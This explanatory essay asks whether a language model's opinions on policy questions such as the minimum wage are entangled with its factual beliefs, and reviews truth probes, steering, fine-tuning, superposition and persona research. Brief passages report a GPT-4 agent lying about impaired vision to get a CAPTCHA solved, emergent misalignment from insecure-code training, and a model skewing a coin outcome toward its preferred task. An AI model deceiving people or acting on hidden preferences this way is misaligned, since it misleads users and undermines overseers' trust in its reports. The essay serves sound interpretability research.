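# Are a language model's stances entangled with its factual world model?

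## What would it mean for a model's opinions and its facts to be entangled?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Some of the questions people ask them have plain answers, such as which country Hanoi is in. Others, such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage, divide informed people, partly because those people want different things. A model's *stance* is the position it expresses on a question of this second kind. Its *factual world model* is what it internally represents as true about the world, as far as researchers can recover this from its internals and behaviour.

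Developers can change a model's stances deliberately or as a by-product of other training. The *separability view* holds that a model's values can change without any change in its factual world model, and vice versa. *Entanglement* is any failure of separability. These failures can be quite different, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Inside the network

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that uses fixed numbers, called *weights*, learned in training. The network first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a lookup table to convert each token into a list of numbers. In an example from Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), "cat" becomes token number 1777, which the table converts into a list that starts with 0.41 and ends with 0.97. The list then passes through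 a stack of *layers*, each of which rewrites it by mixing in information from the other tokens. For instance, "bank" starts with nearly the same list in "river bank" and "savings bank", but after some layers the two lists differ because each has taken in information from the neighbouring words. These lists, one for each token at each layer, are called *activations*.

A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a *direction* in that space can correspond to a property of the text. In the standard example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen", because one direction carries gender and another carries royal rank. The dot product, *a·d*, measures how strongly an activation *a* expresses a property with direction *d*. We compute it by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding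 up the products. Not every property lies along a straight line (Braun thinks it almost certain that some do not), but enough roughly do for the method to be useful.

Researchers find directions with *probes*, small statistical models that predict some property of the input from the activations alone. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with geography. A researcher feeds the network a list of place names, records the activations, and fits a linear regression that predicts each place's coordinates. If the regression for latitude also works on places left out of the fitting, its coefficients give a north–south direction. Researchers can fit a separate probe to each attention head, a part of the network that carries information between tokens. Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, has 32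 layers with 32 heads each, so probing every head takes 1,024 probes.

A *truth probe* does the same for true and false. Several groups have looked for linear subspaces (one direction or a few taken together) that separate true statements from false ones, as described by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use one very simple method. They feed in statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and subtract the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The difference is the truth direction, and a new statement counts as true if its activation lies far enough along it. "Truth" here has a narrow sense, because they use only simple, uncontroversial factual claims and leave out expressions of opinion. They also concede that their probes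 cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

A *steering vector* changes a model's activations, which a probe only reads. To make one for mood, a researcher collects pairs of sentences, one beginning "I am happy today" and the other "I am not happy today", and takes the average difference between their activations. Adding a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model generates text should make the text more cheerful. The activation *a* becomes *a + cv*, where *v* is the vector and *c* sets the strength. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

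*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, as when a company trains a general-purpose model on transcripts from its own help desk. It alters the weights, so the change lasts, and nobody chooses a direction for it.

### Taking a verdict apart

An opinion about policy usually has a factual part and a value part. For example, the American federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and Democrats in Congress proposed $25 in November 2026, as the Houston radio station KTRH reported in *Pay Pals* (2026). Anyone judging an increase has to estimate how many jobs it would eliminate and decide how much those losses matter against higher pay for workers who keep their jobs. The estimate is factual, the weighting is a value judgment, and the verdict, for or against, is the stance.

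The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that analyses bills for Congress, has supplied numbers for an earlier and smaller proposal, a $17 minimum by 2029. Its average estimate was a loss of about 700,000 jobs, SHRM, the association of human-resources professionals, reported, with some 400,000 people lifted out of poverty. In money, CBO's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) put the gain in pay over ten years at $238 billion and the pay lost through reduced employment at $86 billion. Suppose, crudely, that a person supports the rise whenever the gain exceeds the loss times some weight. (This ignores higher prices and lower profits, which CBO also considers.)

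| | Pay gained ($bn) | Pay lost with jobs ($bn) | Weight on lost pay | Balance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 238 | 86 | 1 | +152 | For |
| New value, same estimate | 238 | 86 | 3 | −20 | Against |
| New estimate, same value | 238 | 258 | 1 | −20 | Against |

Someone who comes to think a dollar lost to unemployment is three times as bad as a dollar gained is good will switch sides. Someone whose values stay the same but who now expects three times the job losses will also switch. Both reach the same verdict and feel equally strongly about it, so nobody could tell from the verdict alone which of them had changed their mind about the facts.

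Both routes are open in real life. The estimate is disputed. CBO's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income* notes that many studies find little or no effect on jobs and many others find substantial losses. Agreeing on an estimate doesn't settle the verdict either. When an earlier CBO report predicted that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift nearly a million people out of poverty, both sides of the debate said the report proved them right, according to the trade magazine Restaurant Business.

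In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966, first published in 1953), the economist Milton Friedman accepted that two people can agree on a law's consequences and still disagree about the law. But he guessed that most policy disputes in the West, including the one over the minimum wage, came from different predictions rather than different values. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba tested this guess in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998). They asked 65 labour economists at leading American universities separately for factual estimates, for values (on redistribution, say, or efficiency against equity) and for policy positions. Values alone explained about 51 percent of the variation in support for a higher minimum wage, while estimates of teenage job losses alone explained 2.5 percent. Factual estimates mattered more for affirmative action, where the economists'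 estimates of how much of the pay gap between men and women came from discrimination explained about 20 percent of the variation by themselves.

Fuchs and colleagues also record the objection that perhaps nobody can separate values from estimates, because a person who believes that redistribution is very costly will report caring less about equality for that reason. They were not persuaded, but admitted that they found it hard to devise a test to settle this. Values and factual estimates were correlated in their data more often than chance would produce, though weakly (the median correlation was 0.18). Respondents may have let their values influence their estimates, a temptation Friedman had warned of, or their estimates may have shaped their values. Either way, a little entanglement would not be peculiar to language models, since people show some too.

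One advantage of studying a model is that a researcher can ask it the separate questions as often as necessary. Suppose an intervention turns a model from supporting a $17 minimum wage to opposing it. The researcher can ask how many jobs the increase would eliminate, and can also ask whether the increase would be worth it if it eliminated exactly 700,000 jobs. If the model's estimate stays the same but its answer to the second question flips, the intervention changed the model's values, which is consistent with the separability view. If the estimate rises, that counts against the view.

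Stipulating the figures also guards against the opposite mistake. Training a model on a higher figure for job losses may well turn its verdict against the rise, but that is just the bottom row of the table and is consistent with the separability view. A different answer under the *same* stipulated figures would count against the view, because learning new facts would then have changed the model's values too.

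### Three kinds of entanglement

*Geometric overlap* means that the direction for a stance and the direction for truth are not at right angles in the network's activation space. If *s* and *t* are these directions scaled to length one, their dot product *s·t* measures the overlap. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 or −1 when they lie along the same line. Two random directions in a thousand dimensions typically have a dot product of around 0.03 or −0.03, so even a small value can exceed chance. Braun illustrates the problem with older word vectors, where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "nurse". The gender direction overlapped with the profession direction, so moving along it also changed the job.

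A *steering side effect* occurs when intervening on a model's opinions at run time also changes its factual beliefs, or the reverse. For example, a researcher might add a vector that makes the model more conservative and find that it now predicts greater job losses from a wage rise.

*Training spillover* is the equivalent for fine-tuning, where training on one property changes the other. For example, a model fine-tuned on opinion columns against the minimum wage might then give a higher estimate of the jobs it destroys, even though the columns contain no figures.

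These are three different properties, and a model can have overlap without a steering effect. Adding *c* times *s* to an activation shifts its position along *t* by exactly *c(s·t)*, so if the directions overlap, the output of a truth probe at that layer will change. But a probe shows only that information can be read from the activation. Later layers may not use that direction when they produce an answer, in which case the shift won't affect the answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore test both how well their probes separate true statements from false ones and whether pushing activations along a probe's direction makes the model label false statements as true.

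Steering one property can also affect another when their directions don't overlap. The layers after the intervention are nonlinear, so two properties with orthogonal directions in layer 12 can affect each other by layer 20. A strong enough vector can also make a model's text worse in general, as Braun notes. Factual accuracy would then fall, but it might also fall after an equally strong push in any other direction.

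Overlap is an even less reliable guide to the effects of fine-tuning than to those of steering. Fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network until the output fits the new data, and many different adjustments will fit. Some might leave factual beliefs unchanged even in a model where steering disturbs them, perhaps because the training data includes ordinary factual questions with correct answers. Others might change factual beliefs in a model with no overlap, for instance by teaching it a *persona*, a character or point of view from which to speak, whose opinions and factual beliefs come as a package. Training can also move the directions themselves, so overlap measured before training may not describe the trained model.

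### Four things that may change

Suppose that someone has pushed a model's stance by one of these methods. What should they check?

The text a model produces is the obvious place to start. On the separability view, a change in the model's verdict may also change its tone and choice of evidence, but it should not change the figure the model gives when asked for one. A different choice of evidence can look a lot like a change of fact. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how campaigners use a single estimate of how California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers affected employment. Supporters of the law quote a 2.7 percent fall, while opponents quote 18,000 lost jobs. A model that switched from the percentage to the number of jobs would have changed only its rhetoric.

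A model's text can also differ from what the network represents. Marks and Tegmark describe an agent built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have impaired vision, after writing in its private notes that it should make up an excuse. It is therefore useful to also measure how a truth probe sorts statements into true and false. If the separability view is right, the probe should still sort factual statements the same way. This sorting matters more than the raw scores, because a steering vector that overlaps with the truth direction shifts the score of every statement at that layer by the same amount, which leaves the gap between true and false statements intact.

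Accuracy on ordinary factual questions is a separate matter, because a model could keep its general knowledge and make errors only on politically related facts. The prediction is that a model steered to a new opinion on wages should still translate Spanish nouns and place cities in the right countries as well as before. If accuracy drops everywhere, the more likely cause is general damage from the steering. A sensible control is to steer with a random vector of the same length and check whether accuracy drops as much.

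Finally, *calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 70 percent confident in its answers, about 70 percent of them are correct. If a push raises its confidence in those answers to 95 percent but leaves its accuracy unchanged, a test of accuracy alone will miss the harm. People can be overconfident too. The economists in the survey by Fuchs and colleagues gave ranges that they were 95 percent sure contained the true value, but for most questions a large share of those ranges missed even the average of their colleagues' best estimates. The separability view predicts that a new stance won't change calibration on factual questions. It makes no such prediction about the model's confidence in its verdict on the minimum wage, because there is no answer key for scoring that verdict.

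## Why expect values and beliefs to be separable, and why not?

The view that values and beliefs are separable is much older than language models. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that a belief represents some part of the world and so can be true or false, whereas a desire has no "representative quality" and so can be neither. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) traces the modern version of this idea, which says that beliefs and desires differ in their *direction of fit*: beliefs are meant to match the world, while desires are meant to make the world match them.

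In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration of how beliefs differ from desires. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective has written "eggs" and the basket contains none, the mistake is in his record, and he corrects it by changing the record, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains. If the shopper's own list includes eggs and the basket contains none, the mistake is in what he did, so crossing out the word doesn't correct it. A belief is like the detective's record and a desire is like the shopper's list, even if both contain exactly the same words.

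In 1994, Michael Smith restated the metaphor as a causal claim. Very roughly, people who believe a door is shut tend to lose that belief when they see it open, while people who want it shut tend to keep the desire and close the door. This version appeals to anyone studying machines because it suggests presenting contrary evidence and seeing what changes. Sobel and Copp doubt that this test correctly distinguishes beliefs from desires. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather football fan really does want the 49ers to win but stops wanting it once they start losing, so on Smith's test the desire looks like a belief.

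Some philosophers go further and deny that beliefs and desires are different kinds of state. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* lists "besire" theorists among the opponents of Hume's view that motivation always requires a desire. A besire is a single state that acts as both a belief and a desire. But even if Hume was right, beliefs and desires might not be able to change independently, just as the heart and lungs are different organs but damage to one soon affects the other.

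Decision theory gives Hume's division a mathematical form. An agent has a probability function *P*, for how likely each outcome is, and a utility function *U*, for how good each outcome would be. It scores an act *a* by summing over the possible outcomes *o*:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* given *a*) × *U*(*o*)

New evidence changes the probability function *P* but not the utility function *U*. A programmer can store the two functions in separate files and replace *U* without changing any probability. Language models are not built this way, so any separation between their values and beliefs develops during training.

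Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied the same division to artificial minds. His *orthogonality thesis* is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so an excellent forecaster could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island. He allows for exceptions, such as a very simple system without enough memory for complicated goals, or an intelligent one that urgently wants to become unintelligent. Hume's theory supports the thesis by blocking the objection that enough intelligence would bring beliefs that produce particular motives. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory, because it would be enough if an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override any motives its beliefs produced.

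All this concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal might still be difficult in practice. Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013): if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. That is closer to engineering, but it still leaves open what happens to the beliefs of an existing network when someone changes its goals. Every combination of latitude and longitude is a point on the map, yet a driver who goes north on a road that runs north-east will also end up further east. Fine-tuning may be a road of this kind. (Bostrom's axes also belong to a chart of possible agents, so nothing follows about whether two directions inside one network are at right angles.)

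### Thick concepts

Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argued against dividing facts from values by using ordinary words such as "cruel". If a parent asks what a child's teacher is like and hears "He is very cruel", the answer both describes the man and condemns him. Adding that he is also a very good teacher would be baffling without explaining in what respect. Yet a historian can also write that a monarch's cruelties provoked rebellions, which looks like an ordinary causal claim. Philosophers call such concepts *thick*, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate something but barely describe it.

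A defender of Hume will want to split "cruel" into a fact, "causes deep suffering", and an attitude, "and that is wrong". Putnam replies that the factual part picks out the wrong cases. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel, and someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain.

John McDowell generalised the point in an argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. If "cruel" had a purely descriptive part that covered exactly the right cases, an outsider could learn to apply the word without grasping why anyone disapproves of cruelty. McDowell thought this impossible, because the outsider wouldn't know how to apply the word to new cases. The encyclopedia entry identifies a gap in this argument. Perhaps "selfish" means "bad because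 of some particular instance of putting oneself first", where the context settles which instances count. An outsider then couldn't tell from the description alone when to use the word, but the description and the evaluation would still be separate parts of its meaning.

A language model has to predict when writers will call something cruel, so if McDowell is right, it needs some representation of the outlook behind the word. It can represent that outlook without sharing it. Putnam asks only that a competent speaker be able to imagine holding the evaluative point of view, and an atheist can predict quite well what a believer will call blasphemous. Putnam's argument matters most for sentences such as "The regime was cruel". If a model stops agreeing with that sentence after training on its political stance, there may be no good way to say whether its factual beliefs or its values changed. The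 argument matters much less for sentences such as "Hanoi is in Vietnam", the kind Marks and Tegmark used to build their truth probes.

Putnam also argues, more broadly, that choosing between hypotheses requires standards such as simplicity, coherence and success in past predictions, and that these standards are values too. Nobody can show that they lead to the truth without relying on them. People who trust the record of past predictions and people who trust a party or a religious authority can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Training that changed which sources a model relies on would therefore change its factual estimates by changing one of its values. The separability view is usually about moral and political values, but political outlooks tend to include views about whom to trust.

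### What prediction teaches

A more mundane reason to expect entanglement is that opinions and factual claims appear together in training text. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all newspaper columns on the minimum wage oppose an increase, and that 80 percent of those mention large job losses, compared with 20 percent of the supporting columns. A good predictor would put the chance of such a mention at 50 percent before reading any of a column, and at 80 percent after reading that the columnist opposes the increase. The inference also works in reverse, since a column that mentions large job losses has an 80 percent chance of opposing the increase. A network that didn't learn this connection would predict both the opinions and the factual claims less accurately.

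Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make the general point about prediction. To continue a story about a woman who asks a rival for a job reference, a model needs some representation of what each character wants and believes, and to continue a speech by Barack Obama it needs a model of Obama. (All three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.)

But predicting what opponents will claim about job losses is different from treating the claim as true. A network could represent the figure a columnist will give separately from the number of jobs really at risk. The training objective allows this, and keeping track of the real number would help the network predict text by careful writers. So the statistics of text are a good reason to expect a link between a stance and the claims that go with it, but a weaker reason to expect a link between the stance and what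 the network represents as true.

### Too many features for the space

Even unrelated properties might also overlap if a network lacks room to represent them separately. *Superposition* occurs when a network represents more features, or properties of its input, than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated it in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave one dimension each to the two most important and dropped the other three. It kept all five when each was absent 90 percent of the time, arranging their directions like the points of a pentagon.

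Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is about 0.31. If only feature 2 is active, with a value of 1, a readout along the direction of its neighbour, feature 1, gives 0.31 instead of 0. This false signal is called *interference*. The network can remove it with a nonlinear step that subtracts 0.31 and sets any negative result to zero, but this also shrinks a genuine 1 to 0.69. If both neighbours of feature 1 are active at once, the false reading is 0.62 and the subtraction removes only half of it, so the scheme works only when features rarely occur together.

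Larger networks have more room than this. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the width a network needs depends on how its features are read back. In theoretical models, a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number active at once. More elaborate decoders that exploit sparsity need a width roughly proportional to that number. Truth probes are usually linear, so interference could make part of a probe's reading leakage from a stance active in the same sentence. If the network's later layers filter that leakage out, truth and stance would overlap geometrically, but steering one would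 have no side effect on the other.

Still, superposition gives little reason to expect stance and truth in particular to overlap. A lack of space would make truth overlap slightly with thousands of unrelated features. And a network gains most by separating features that are often active together, as stances and factual claims are in political writing. If the overlap had the same sign across many political topics and several models, the shared statistics of text would explain it better than a lack of space. Elhage and colleagues also say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy ones.

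### One network, many characters

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model falls between separability and wholesale entanglement. During *pre-training*, the long first phase of learning to predict text, a network learns to simulate many personas, each with its own knowledge, opinions and manner. Later training to make it a helpful assistant mostly refines one of these personas, including its preferences, beliefs and goals. *The Persona Selection Model* formalizes this as updating on evidence. When developers train a network to give a certain reply to a certain prompt, hypotheses about the assistant that predicted the reply gain weight, and those that predicted otherwise lose it.

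Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. When asked an unrelated question, the model then also claimed that the United States has 38 states. Here is how this could happen. Suppose that nineteenth-century writers make up 1 percent of a network's personas and use the old name for a bird 90 percent of the time, while modern writers use it 1 percent of the time. One old name raises the probability that the persona is a nineteenth-century writer from 1 percent to 48 percent, and a second raises it to 99 percent. The training data included nothing about the number of states. The model got the number from the nineteenth-century persona, since the United States had 38 states from 1876 to 1889.

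If this account is right, stance training should mainly change a model's answers to factual questions on which people who hold the stance disagree with people who don't. A model trained to oppose a higher minimum wage might give a higher estimate of job losses, but it should still place Hanoi in Vietnam. The effect of training should also depend on what the data implies about the speaker. Training a model to write insecure code that nobody asked for can make it broadly malicious, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, because writing it on request doesn't imply bad character.

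None of this shows whether the network's own world model has changed. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character declares that water boils at 50°C. The author may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may share the mistake. They also describe a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Suppose its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or switch to playing Bob, whose denial would be honest. In both cases the network would still contain the results of the Games.

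Stance training might likewise change which character speaks without changing what the underlying network, the "author", represents as true. Values and beliefs would then be separable in the network but not in what the assistant says. Researchers have begun to test this by training models to adopt other worldviews and applying truth probes.

Some evidence for the persona account comes from inside networks. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations of several models that tracks how closely a model is acting as its usual assistant. Steering the models away from the assistant end of this direction made them more likely to identify as other entities. Marks and colleagues report that the direction exists before assistant training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters. This shows that a persona can correspond to a direction, but not that opinions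 and factual beliefs change together along it. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

### Why choices are not enough

Suppose a model is deciding whether to approve a chemical plant whose benefits are worth 0.8 on some scale. It puts the risk of a serious leak at 10 percent and values a leak at −5, so the expected harm is −0.5 and it approves. After training on its political stance, it refuses. As with the minimum wage, either a new value for the harm or a new estimate of the risk would explain the change.

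| | Probability of a leak | Value of a leak | Expected harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | −5 | −0.5 | Approve |
| Value changed | 10% | −10 | −1 | Refuse |
| Belief changed | 20% | −5 | −1 | Refuse |

A 10 percent risk valued at −10 and a 20 percent risk valued at −5 both have an expected value of −1, so the two retrained models would reach the same verdict on this plant whatever its benefits. So would a model that put the risk at 50 percent and valued a leak at −2. The *identification problem* is that the choices determine only the product of the probability and the value, and infinitely many pairs have the same product.

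A side bet can sometimes separate beliefs from values. A bet that gives a prize worth 1 if there is a leak, and nothing otherwise, is worth 0.1 to a model that puts the risk at 10 percent and 0.2 to one that puts it at 20 percent, however bad each thinks a leak would be. But this assumes that the prize is worth the same whether or not there is a leak. If the prize is clean bottled water, which might be worth twice as much after a leak, the first model will also value the bet at 0.2.

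The method also assumes that the agent chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption and proved a stronger result. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases, so the behaviour is *p*(*R*). Even an observer who knew what someone would do in every possible situation could not work out *R*, because for any *R* there is a planner that produces the same behaviour. For example, any behaviour is consistent with the person wanting nothing and acting this way regardless, wanting to do exactly what they do and succeeding perfectly, or wanting the opposite and always choosing the worst way to get it.

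Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't solve this problem by choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do, because the absurd theories are among the simplest, and a sensible account of a person's wants and biases is about as complex as one with all the wants reversed. The observer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and behaviour alone can't supply them. They see this as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". Their division differs from the one between beliefs and values, because they would count a false belief as part of the planner, along with every other failing. But the same difficulty arises in separating beliefs from values, since a model that refuses the plant may think leaks more likely, mind them more, or simply have multiplied wrongly.

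A model's preferences can affect its answer when a researcher asks how likely a leak is, because answering is also behaviour. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide the model's task. The model is to work out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The user's last sentence broke off just before the result, and when the model was made to continue it, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.

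Across 50 versions of the message, the model systematically favoured the side of the coin that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before assistant training usually gave each side about 50 percent. The training presumably taught it nothing about coins. Marks and colleagues suggest three explanations, all of which fit this output: the network may have preferences of its own, it may have learned to expect events to go as the assistant would like, or the assistant's traits may carry over into other voices.

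A network's activations provide evidence that its output lacks, since two models could refuse the same plants and state the same probabilities while their activations differed. Beliefs are easier to probe than values, because researchers can fit a truth probe on statements with known answers and apply it to claims about leaks, whereas values have no such answers. If the probe sorted claims about the frequency of leaks the same way before and after the training, a change in belief would be a less likely explanation.

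A probe alone would not settle the question. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength and rank a successful probe near the bottom. Stronger claims require intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behaviour. To show that the model rejects the plant because its estimate of the leak risk has risen, a researcher would have to find where the network represents the 20 percent, set it back to 10, and see whether the model approves the plant again.

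## Do models have an internal representation of factual truth?

A truth probe can show whether a new stance has altered a model's beliefs only if it measures beliefs. Simple probes work very well for plain, undisputed facts, even on subjects very different from those used to build the probes. They do worse on claims that take several steps to check, and their scores on politically disputed claims change with the character the model is playing.

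### How to build a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark use sets of sentences, with each set following a fixed template, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Within each set, the sentences differ little except in their specific words and whether they are true.

To choose which activations to read, they ran a model on a true sentence placing Toronto in Canada and saved the activations. Then they ran it on the same sentence with Chicago in place of Toronto, replacing one activation at a time with its saved counterpart. If a swap moved the model's answer from "false" towards "true", that activation carried something the answer depended on. Swaps had this effect over the city's name, around the full stop that ends the sentence, and at the end of the prompt, just before the model answered. The full stop is a natural place for a probe because each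 token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the full stop comes after the whole claim.

In symbols, with *μ*⁺ and *μ*⁻ for the average activations of the true and false statements, their truth direction is

*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

After subtracting the overall average from a new activation *x*, the probe converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

*p*(*x*) = σ(*θ·x*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

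Suppose a toy network's activations have only two numbers, and true statements average (1, 0.5) while false ones average (−1, −0.5). Then *θ* is (2, 1). A new statement at (0.5, 0.2) has a dot product of 1.2 with *θ* and a score of 0.77, so it counts as true.

*Logistic regression*, the main alternative, has the same formula for the score but finds its direction *w* by minimising the total error on the labelled examples:

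*L*(*w*) = −Σ [*y* log *p*(*x*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*(*x*))]

Here *y* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Logistic regression finds a direction that separates the examples well, but the network may represent truth along a different one. For example, if the directions for truth and sentence length overlap, logistic regression will find a direction tilted away from sentence length, so that length doesn't interfere with the scores.

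Marks and Tegmark found that the choice of probe matters when they intervene on a model's activations. They trained two probes, one using difference of means and one using logistic regression, on statements about cities and their negations. They then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's answer moved towards its usual answer for true ones, with 0 for no movement and 1 for the full distance. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, difference of means scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33, although the two probes were about equally good at classifying the Spanish statements.

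The last step is to test the probe on new topics, because a probe trained and tested on cities may have learned something specific to cities rather than truth. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95 percent accuracy. The two sets share no obvious feature except that their statements are true or false.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether a probe would find a "truth direction" in any large enough collection of numbers by giving Llama 3.1 8B, a successor to Llama 2, random weights. They measured success by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. Their four kinds of probe scored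 between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, and all four scored 1 with the real weights.

### Truth without labels

Labels come from people, which is awkward if the aim is to find out what the model represents as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs none, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a question such as "Is Hanoi in Vietnam?", answers it both "Yes" and "No", and records the two activations, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻. One answer must be true and the other false, so their scores should add up to 1. CCS looks for the direction that minimises the average, over many such pairs, of

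[1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻)]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term penalises scores that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving everything 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 produce a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 produce 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Truth isn't the only property that behaves like this. If a story's main character has an opinion on the question, she also agrees with exactly one of the two answers. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises two critiques along these lines. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary probe with an identical loss. They also found that unsupervised probes fail in practice when truth isn't the most prominent feature of the data. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reran CCS and an earlier supervised probe by Azaria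 and Mitchell. Neither probe generalised to negated versions of the statements, even when the training data included some negations. They also argued that a probe may find a property that merely correlates with truth in the training data, such as being commonly believed.

The failure on negation is damaging because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" can't both be true. A probe that gives both a high score is measuring something other than truth, perhaps how closely the two names are associated. Marks and Tegmark address this by training probes on statements and their opposites together. A close association between the names then goes with truth in the original statements and with falsehood in their opposites, so the probe can't rely on it. This made their probes more accurate on new topics, mainly because they handled other negated statements better.

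Bao and colleagues instead attribute probe failures to the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B version. The researchers conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But their threshold for success is low, since they count any AUROC better than chance (0.5).

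Neither reply addresses the point about common belief. Bao and colleagues themselves think their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. The two coincide on easy questions, such as where Hanoi is, so testing the probes on more of these questions won't distinguish them.

### Harder claims

Using Llama 3.1 8B, Bao and colleagues also took probes trained on single statements and tested them on harder material. The probes beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", on exam questions and on trivia. When the model answered each trivia question 20 times, 55 percent of its answers were right. One probe accepted 80 percent of the answers, and 64 percent of those were right, which is an improvement but still far below the near-perfect scores on simple facts.

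Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested where probes fail, mainly in the instruction-trained version of the same model. One cause of failure is the choice of layer. A probe for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated statements was near 0, meaning it systematically ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers it worked on both kinds. The early probes had mostly detected *polarity*, whether a sentence affirms or denies something.

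Probes can also transfer poorly from easier statements to harder ones. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and versions with five cities. A probe trained on the two-city lists scored only 0.57 on the five-city lists, while a probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82. So the activations contain information about whether the longer statements are true, but the first probe's direction misses most of it. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

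Even the wording of the prompt changes a model's truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Probes trained on arithmetic also generalised better to facts about cities when the question was included.

These limits matter for political claims. A model may be able to recall that Hanoi is in Vietnam, but estimating how many jobs a minimum-wage rise would eliminate is closer to the tasks on which probes do badly, because the answer depends on the size of the rise, the current wage and other factors.

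### One direction or several?

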